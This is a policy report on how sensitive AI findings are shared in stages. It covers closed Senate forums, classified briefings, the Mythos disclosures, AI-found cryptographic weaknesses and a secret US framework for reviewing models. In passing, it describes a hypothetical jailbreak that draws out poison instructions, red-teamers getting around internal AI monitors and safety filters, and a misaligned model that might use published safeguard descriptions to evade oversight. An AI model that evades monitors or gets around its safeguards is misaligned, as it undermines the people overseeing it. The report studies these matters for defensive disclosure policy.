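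The published guest list let outsiders see this imbalance in advance, but it was harder to establish what happened in the room. The organisers had promised a readout, and Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. According to Fortune (2024), he said that "every single person raised their hand". Because the guests' names were public, he had in effect disclosed how each of them answered. But the question was so broad that people who wanted a licensing agency could give the same answer as people who wanted a few voluntary standards.

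Eight more forums followed that autumn. In May 2024 the four organisers, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap of where the Senate might act on AI policy. An appendix listed the more than 150 experts who had taken part in the nine forums and linked to their written statements. The organisers had hoped for an "unvarnished discussion", so they closed the doors to encourage candour rather than to protect dangerous information.

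Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of what people said at the forums. Their group had written to Schumer in June 2023, objecting to private briefings for senators and asking for the materials. No court or information commissioner could order him to hand them over, so critics had to rely on letters and the press. The news site Tech Policy Press compiled an independent account of the forums.

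Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. This is hard to establish, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023 without passing a major law. Their narrower complaint, that outsiders could not assess what executives told senators, is easier to defend. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science adviser, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private, but that "there's no accountability for what's said".

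### Classified briefings for legislators

The classified Senate briefing of July 2023 took place two months before the first forum. *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (Elkind, 2023) reported that officials from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would explain how the government was using and investing in AI. About 70 of the 100 senators attended, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

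Here the executive branch controlled the information, because it decides what is classified and which officials may present it. The public learned the date, the broad subject and the names of several speakers. Afterwards it also heard senators' impressions, such as Schumer's remark about a "wake up call". Those impressions showed that at least one senator was worried, but did not help outsiders judge whether the worry was justified.

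In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in separate classified sessions, which let each company speak without its rival listening. Staff often draft the questions and bills that members use, so briefing them can matter even when no member attends.

An aide later said the sessions covered recent models and their effect on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. According to Anews, they also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was running "industrial-scale" efforts to copy American models. The aide's description does not identify the classified information. Companies cannot classify their own product plans, but they may need a classified session to discuss what the government has told them about threats or what it has found in joint tests.

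A request for a classified briefing can also fail. On 14 September 2026 Schumer, by then Senate minority leader, asked the Trump administration to brief all senators on how the government tests frontier models before release, how it keeps advanced chips and other technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

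Schumer's statement seeking a classified Senate briefing on AI gave no date for it and did not name the officials he wanted to hear from (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). There appears to be no public report that the briefing took place. The review framework he asked about, which stems from Executive Order 14409, was still unpublished on 6 October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

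Schumer had less leverage than in 2023, when he led the majority and a president of his own party was willing to send officials. Senators can arrange other private briefings without the administration. Bernie Sanders planned one for 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Such experts can explain what is publicly known, but they cannot tell senators what the government's classified tests have found.

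Legislators may learn little even from a briefing that the law requires. In September 2026 a Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a classified briefing on defence strategy rather than AI. Boston 25 News reported their reactions in *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", while another Republican, Jim Banks, said it had "answered all my questions". The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, declined to discuss a classified session. Without a public record, voters could not judge whether Cramer's criticism was fair.

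Schumer's three subjects also need different levels of secrecy. Knowing the weak points of a particular power grid could help an attacker, but knowing the general rules for testing models probably would not. Five Democratic senators had suggested a better format in August, when they questioned the administration about its restrictions on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That format requires officials to separate secret material from the rest, so one sensitive detail does not keep the whole answer from the public.

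### Senator Warner's sentence about Mythos

The clearest recent example of information leaving a restricted setting is a remark by Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, at the public hearing on 11 June 2026. While arguing for mandatory tests of AI models before release, he said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

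The public therefore knew about the test through one legislator's summary of what a general had told him. On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious version. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, the company's scheme to give selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find and repair flaws. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

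Finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it, since an attacker may need to exploit several flaws in succession to reach anything valuable. Warner described successful break-ins to nearly all the systems, but the official confirmed only that flaws were found and did not support the words "almost all". The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so it remains unconfirmed how many systems the agencies tested, how far Mythos got into any of them, and how much human experts helped.

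The claim became less accurate as it spread. Shashank Joshi quoted Warner in The Economist to show how potent Mythos was. People on social media misreported this as the NSA confirming a breach, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts. The event was a test of the government's own defences, not an outside intrusion. Joshi then wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". He regretted leaving out that caveat.

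Joshi's caveat was his own judgement rather than an account of the test's design, so it does not settle what happened either. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives outside the government wrote in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". However, they were asking the administration to lift its restrictions on the models, and they did not say they knew anything about the classified test.

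Warner's remark probably gave attackers little practical help. It belonged at about level 2 on the five-level scale for the hospital flaw, since he named a broad kind of system but no particular system or flaw. It may have encouraged a hostile government to look harder. It alarmed the public without informing them. Officials could have added whether Mythos had entered any system or had only found flaws, whether the testers had first given it access that an outsider would lack, and whether repairs were complete. News about repairs might have to wait, but saying whether Mythos had entered any system would reveal almost nothing about how to attack.

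Warner was also unusually free to speak. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings, although the Senate can discipline a member who reveals its confidential business. It is not publicly known whether what Rudd told him was classified. An NSA employee or a company engineer who had said the same thing in public might have lost a clearance or a job. All 100 senators have the same constitutional protection, so a classified briefing for all of them creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, in which the senator most convinced that the public should know can decide for the rest.

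The episode also shows why corrections are difficult. An official who knew that Warner had exaggerated could say so only by revealing more about the test. The one who did speak insisted on anonymity, so the more accurate account came 12 days later from someone readers could not question.

### Publishing findings without names

After many closed meetings, the organisers publish a report that describes participants' views without attributing them. This fits the Chatham House Rule if the report does not reveal who attended. Some organisers publish the guest list separately, with the guests' agreement, and withhold only who said what.

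The Senate roadmap takes the second approach. It attributes its findings to the group, though readers can look up who attended each forum. For instance, it describes "wide agreement" that workers from manual jobs to the executive suite were concerned about AI's effect on their employment. Readers cannot tell whether this point came mainly from union leaders, who represent anxious workers, or from executives, who might be expected to play it down. It would be stronger evidence of agreement if it came from both.

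Leaving out names helps when a participant admits something against their employer's interest. An engineer could describe a failed safety test without being treated as speaking for the company. But it also lets a company promote its position as the view of "experts". If three of 20 participants work for firms that would benefit from a proposal, readers need to know whether the support came from those three or from the other 17.

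A report can partly solve this problem by giving how many people held each view and what kind of organisation they came from. It can also distinguish claims from evidence, so that "two company participants said their models had improved sharply" does not become "models have improved sharply". The biosecurity board's report on the bird flu papers went further by giving the dissenters' reasons alongside the majority's.

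Such descriptions can identify people by accident. The first Insight Forum had three union leaders, so a remark attributed to "a union leader" could have come from any of them, but "a screenwriters' representative" would have identified Meredith Stiehm, the president of the Writers Guild. Organisers who publish a guest list should use categories broad enough to include several guests, or ask the speaker before using a narrower one.

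Removing names from a report does not make a dangerous technical detail any safer, so an organiser has to edit the report once to protect people it might expose and again to remove hazardous information it might spread.

Readers should also be able to see that something has been left out. Under the statute in govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees*, a US agency that deletes identifying details from certain published records to protect someone's privacy must explain the deletion in writing and normally mark where it occurred. The organiser of an expert meeting has no such duty but could do the same, for example by noting that a paragraph on an unfixed flaw will be published once the fix is ready.

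The Insight Forums avoided some of these difficulties. Participants spoke in private but also submitted written statements under their own names, which the roadmap's appendix made available. Anyone could hold Meta or a union to its written position without knowing what its representative had said in the room. But the statements cannot show whether an executive told senators something different in person, which is what critics of the forums most wanted to know.

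## How sensitive findings are shared in stages with those who can act on them

An organiser who removes a dangerous detail from a public report still has to decide who should receive that detail, because somebody usually needs it to fix the problem. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different levels of detail about the same finding. The biosecurity board tried this with the bird flu papers in 2011, and Navaie's four disclosure levels are a version of it.

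An AI company might discover a way of wording requests that makes its own model and three rivals' models give usable instructions for a poison. Whoever holds a finding like this splits it into five parts: its existence, its severity, the parties it affects, the method behind it and the full evidence. Each part goes first to the people who can act on it, with a date or condition for telling others.

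| Part of the finding | Who needs it first | When others could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: safeguards against questions about poisons can fail | Legislators and the public | At once |
| Severity: how good the instructions are, and whom they would help | Safety institutes and health officials | At once, in general terms |
| Affected parties: the four models | The three rival companies | When all four companies have blocked the wording |
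| Method: the wording itself | Engineers at the four companies | When it no longer works on any model in wide use |
| Full evidence: the models' answers | A few testers who know about poisons | Possibly never |

Seniority is a poor guide to how much detail someone needs. For example, a junior engineer at a rival company needs the wording of a jailbreak prompt to block it, but a health minister can do nothing with that wording.

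Computer security researchers have shared findings in stages like these for decades, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker issues a repair within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the repair. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. This alerts users early without giving attackers the technical details. Without a deadline, makers could keep flaws secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix them.

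A publication deadline makes less sense when the problem an AI finding describes cannot be fixed. No fix can reach the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so publishing, after 90 days, a way to remove their safeguards would help attackers without putting useful pressure on anyone. Other findings, such as a cheap way to train a dangerous skill, concern AI models in general, so there is no single developer to notify. The hospitals or water companies at risk can prepare for misuse but cannot fix the model. In such cases, whoever holds the finding could wait to publish until a condition is met, such as a freely available model already being able to do the same thing, and set a date to check.

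AI developers have an advantage over most software makers because they can discover a dangerous ability before releasing the model, when they can still withhold it.

### Four proposals for who should know what

In 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be transparent with the public and to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, when they could not publish it. The commitments did not specify which details developers would share or when. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) found that none of the earlier voluntary agreements they reviewed required developers to report dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 and published its safety report in August.

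Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research propose dividing each dangerous capability into precursors, the lesser abilities that a model would probably acquire first. They arrange these in zones leading towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. If the red line were a model that could carry out an entire cyberattack alone, an early precursor might be recognising known software flaws, and a later one writing working attacks on unknown flaws.

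When a developer's tests first revealed a precursor, the developer would report it to a safety institute. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line, classifying it if necessary. It would also exchange information with institutes abroad that could keep it secure.

Early reports would give officials time to prepare, but they would also be the least certain. The zones depend on developers agreeing on which abilities come first, and a model may not acquire skills in the order a person would. The model could skip a zone, leaving the institute with no warning. Classifying the results would also be difficult in the United States if a company had produced them without the government's help. Pistillo and Stix deliberately leave aside what the public should learn.

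*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, March 2025) examines sharing among AI safety institutes. Unlike Britain and the United States, most members of the international network of safety institutes have no frontier developers, and they depend on those two countries for information. For anything that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it could contain sensitive commercial information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

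If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information with the network by default. This category, which Thurnherr calls "No Brainers", includes standards for testing models and managing risk, software for testing, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. If the answer to either question is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should withhold it from the network for now, though they might share it with a close ally. This category includes model weights, access to unreleased models, pre-release test results, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

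The middle category, the "Gray Area", covers cases in which at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes. It contains much of what another institute would most like to know:

- early results of safety research
- forecasts of what models will be able to do
- detailed testing methods
- test results that the institutes share only after a model's release

Thurnherr recommends deciding case by case how to share sensitive findings. A detailed testing method would let more institutes run the test, but it could also show a malicious person how to draw out the ability being tested. A risk estimate could give that person a reason to seek access to a model. Even results from a model already on the market could annoy its developer, which might then share less with the institute.

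That last concern is about keeping companies cooperative, not about public danger. It matters because, as Thurnherr notes, an institute that can't compel a company to share information depends on the company's goodwill. An institute with legal powers could move some test results out of the Gray Area, even though they would be no safer to share. The analysis also starts from the interests of Britain and the United States. A country about to let its hospitals use a new model might benefit more from getting the results before release than after.

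Pistillo and Stix want institutes to exchange warnings about unreleased models, while Thurnherr would keep test results for such models from the network by default. The risk of leaks supports Thurnherr's caution, since sharing a result with ten institutes could easily mean that 200 people know it. But Pistillo and Stix would exchange information only with institutes that could protect it, which could mean a few allies instead of the whole network. A short warning that a model had entered a new zone would also be less risky to share than the full test results.

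Some models do their most important work before anyone outside the company can use them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that developers use for sensitive internal tasks, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's computer systems. A compromised model doing such work could sabotage safety research or corrupt its successor's training.

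Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They ask, for example, whether a model works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

The public would receive general summaries. Regulators, or outside experts who had signed confidentiality agreements, would receive the sensitive details, such as where a model is used in the training process and how much autonomy it has there. Other information would reach the public later. For example, a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, then publish this after a short delay. The developer would also report scores on relevant tests after every major update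 or every 90 days, whichever came first.

There is some evidence that giving a few outsiders extensive access is useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them. Both exercises required more detail than a general summary would have given.

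Many of the risks that Charnock and colleagues discuss are commercial. A developer may not want rivals to learn about a new training run, or the public to learn how little supervision its models receive, but neither reason makes the information an information hazard. A description of safeguards is different because it could help an attacker evade them. Charnock and colleagues add that it could also help a misaligned model evade them, a risk that ordinary software does not pose.

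The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* dealt with a different kind of finding, an estimate of how a disaster might happen. A risk model traces the steps from a danger to the harm it causes and estimates how likely each step is. One of the two methods discussed, a Bayesian network, shows how the probability of each step depends on the others. In a cyberattack, for example, later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do.

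Numerical estimates for each step help a defender decide where to spend money, but they could also show an attacker which step most needs help. The 22 experts therefore had good reason to prefer sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios narrowly. But narrow sharing makes the published conclusion harder to check. Two analysts who disagree about one early step can reach very different totals, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell why. Publishing the main assumptions and a range of results would help without revealing every number.

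| Proposal | What the public would receive | What others would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Stix | Not covered | Safety institutes: early signs of dangerous capabilities, before release |
| Thurnherr | Not covered | The network of institutes: standards and tools; close allies: possibly some results before release |
| Charnock and colleagues | General summaries in all four categories | Regulators and vetted outsiders: details of computing power, training and autonomy |
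| *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* | General insights | Trusted technical bodies: detailed scenarios and parameters |

Only the two later proposals specify what the public would get. Under the earlier two, legislators and voters would depend on a safety institute to tell them what mattered.

### What the law lets companies remove

California has turned part of this approach into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks.

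A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The requirement to give a reason for redactions should help readers tell whether a developer is protecting trade secrets or the public. A developer that removes three pages about a biological test, for example, should say which reason applies. But the law sets no date for restoring the material, and no official has to approve a redaction before publication, so a vague reason could go unchallenged.

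California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Californians cannot obtain these reports through a public records request. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

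This arrangement resembles the tiers that Charnock and colleagues recommend, but they point out that SB 53 does not specify what developers should disclose about internal use. They make the same criticism of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to describe, in a report on each model, how they have used it and expect to use it. One company could describe its models' autonomy in detail and another could do so in a sentence, and both would comply.

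STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its first version covers tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. A company following it would report what each test measured, how the company ran the test, how people did on the same questions, and how the results affected its decisions. Readers could then judge much of the test's quality without seeing the dangerous questions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template. Because the standard covers only reporting, a company could follow it and still describe a weak test, but readers could see the weakness more easily.

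### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied staged disclosure to an entire model in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly but limited access to Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic wanted to give these organisations and the launch partners a head start on attackers.

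Anthropic gave everyone else a description of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that it published detailed test results and reported a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development, and that they reported being four times as productive with it on average. The public therefore learned that the model existed and how serious its abilities were, but few people could check those claims by using it.

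Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws Mythos had found because, it said, more than 99% of them were still unpatched. For some, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document about the flaw. The hash reveals nothing useful about the document, but even a small change to the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. Until then, the hash shows only that some document exists, not that the flaw is real.

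A limited release also leaves some people less protected than others. A large bank with access can search its own software for flaws, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. Repairs can create a risk for those who install them late, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A capable AI model makes that comparison easier. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, predicted "two years of pretty scary disclosures" as AI exposes old flaws, though he expects software to be safer in the end.

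Mythos Preview could also find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In July Anthropic reported that the model had improved the known attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. Neither result affected a system in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

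### Anthropic's lattice findings

A more important result followed in November. Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. The US standards body, NIST, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on difficult problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra structure, which makes the calculations faster but might also give attackers something to exploit.

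Anthropic's unreleased models found a way to exploit it in theory. Their method would run on a quantum computer, and the computation it needs would grow more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the structured parts of the lattice became larger. For a lattice with a fixed number of parts, each of size n, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the growth as n^O(log n). As an illustration of this kind of growth, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies n^(log₂ n) by 2^17, or about 131,000, whereas it multiplies 2^n by 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

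The attack is still useless against the standards, which keep n at 256 and increase security by adding more parts. Raising n instead would favour the attack. The review group, a panel of independent cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier methods need far fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice.

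Anthropic shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November. It also gave drafts to the US government and other outside cryptographers before publishing four papers on 30 November. The group published its assessment the same day, recommending that organisations continue to adopt the new standards and make their systems easy to change if a standard fails. Three of the papers were somewhat reassuring because they strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

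This was a success by the usual tests of coordinated disclosure, because experts had two weeks to check the work and the public received both the evidence and an independent opinion of it. But rumours reached the public first. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a method that would break RSA, but did not know how far to believe them. Four days later an app developer repeated a claim that a leading AI company had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show".

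Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, tried to calm people before publication by writing that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". His complaint has merit, because saying that the work did not affect RSA would not have helped attackers, and Anthropic could have said so when the rumours began while still holding the papers back for review.

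However, companies have a reason to hesitate before denying rumours. If they deny every false one, people will take their silence about a true one as confirmation. That might have happened within days, because governments and companies were about to discuss another discovery whose details they wanted to keep secret.

### The discovery that officials have not described

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

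An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to the version of its article in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made the discovery. Prince also said that the matter was separate. Readers could easily have assumed otherwise, because Anthropic's papers had been published two days before the warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) had earlier reported that the connection was unclear, though the new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

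The companies had told the government privately, and at least one internet infrastructure company received a briefing before the details became public. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," Prince wrote on 2 December, adding that he could not yet give all the details. *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026) includes the full post. A day before the warning, he had told Nolan that such results would need to be "very carefully shared with critical parties", but nobody has published a list of those parties.

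The public learned that there had been a discovery, that officials did not consider it an immediate and widespread threat, and how to respond. Officials withheld the method, the evidence, the names of the companies and the type of cryptography. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reported that Prince went a little further and advised people to treat anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected. He also moved Cloudflare's deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

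His advice does not prove that either method is broken. The NSA's guidance suggested larger versions of existing methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure for systems that cannot yet change, which would be odd if the discovery had broken RSA at every key size. But officials trying to hide which method was weak might also avoid changing their usual advice about it.

In this case, there are good reasons to warn people before explaining the danger. Organisations can repair the weakness by adopting the new standards, but this takes years. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. If attackers had a 2% chance each month of discovering the same weakness, they would have about a 6% chance of finding it during a three-month software repair, but a 62% chance over four years.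 Secrecy alone is unlikely to last long enough, so defenders need to start early.

Publishing a method for breaking the old encryption could expose years of private correspondence even after everyone has adopted the new standards. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they are able to, and changing the encryption does not protect messages that have already been copied. A decision about when to publish should therefore consider how long the stolen information stays sensitive, as well as how many systems remain unrepaired.

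The partial warning also caused problems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still upgrade quickly. Bitcoin, whose owners rely on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by as much as 14% on 3 December. Shares in Cloudflare, which sells protection against this sort of threat, rose by 15%, according to *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting About the End of the Internet"* (Landymore, 2026). These movements show that early knowledge of a finding can be worth a lot of money, though they do not show that anyone misused a briefing. People who receive such briefings should have to agree not to trade on them.

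Officials could have reduced the confusion at little risk by stating in the warning itself that it did not concern Anthropic's papers. Naming the type of cryptography would have been a harder decision. It would have helped companies choose which systems to upgrade first, but also shown a rival with a capable AI model where to search.

The White House's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, mainly to set dates for carrying out their voluntary safety accord. CNA (2026) reported that, on cryptography, the participants repeated the government's assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat. By then at least eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, had publicly supported the call to upgrade encryption, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Their support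 showed that companies with something to lose took the warning seriously, but outside cryptographers still had nothing to examine.

OpenAI has tried to avoid creating such findings at all. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. By contrast, the Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to work with cryptographers to test the systems people depend on, and to share what they tried, how hard they tried and which systems held up. If OpenAI stops looking, it will have no such findings to leak, but it also gives up the chance to warn defenders about a weakness that a less careful developer may find anyway.

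## The unpublished United States framework for reviewing frontier models

In the summer of 2026 the White House completed a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, went through it with a group of leading companies and decided not to publish it. Some of the material behind such a review, such as test questions, could help an attacker, but much of the rest is ordinary administration, such as who examines a model and for how long. The question is whether a few dangerous details can justify keeping the whole policy from the public.

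### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create two things.

One was "a classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' cyber abilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

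The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered model. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not label this framework classified, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that it does not require anyone to publish the framework either.

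The order's 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may use the model before everyone else. A bank on the list could have a long head start over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework limits that head start.

The order also rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days later the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a release in other ways. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to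 an AI model. At first only partners chosen by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners vetted by the government. Developers invited to join a voluntary review that summer therefore had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused.

### The decision not to publish

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies.

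White House staff went over the finished framework with selected companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also listed Microsoft. Officials told the companies they would not release the text. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026).

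Some of the contents soon reached the press anyway. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models, whose developers do not release the weights, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Nolan's sources added that developers should submit models close to launch, and that officials from several parts of the administration would review them. The government would hold each model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of access to it and limit its use by the company's own employees. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were also considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

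In a brief public defence, the administration said that parts of the evaluation legitimately needed to remain secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold the tests, but it does not explain why officials withheld a document that one of them had just called unclassified.

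Critics who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had produced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian body in charge of frontier AI, objected to the security agencies' role and argued that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

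In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sent them to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

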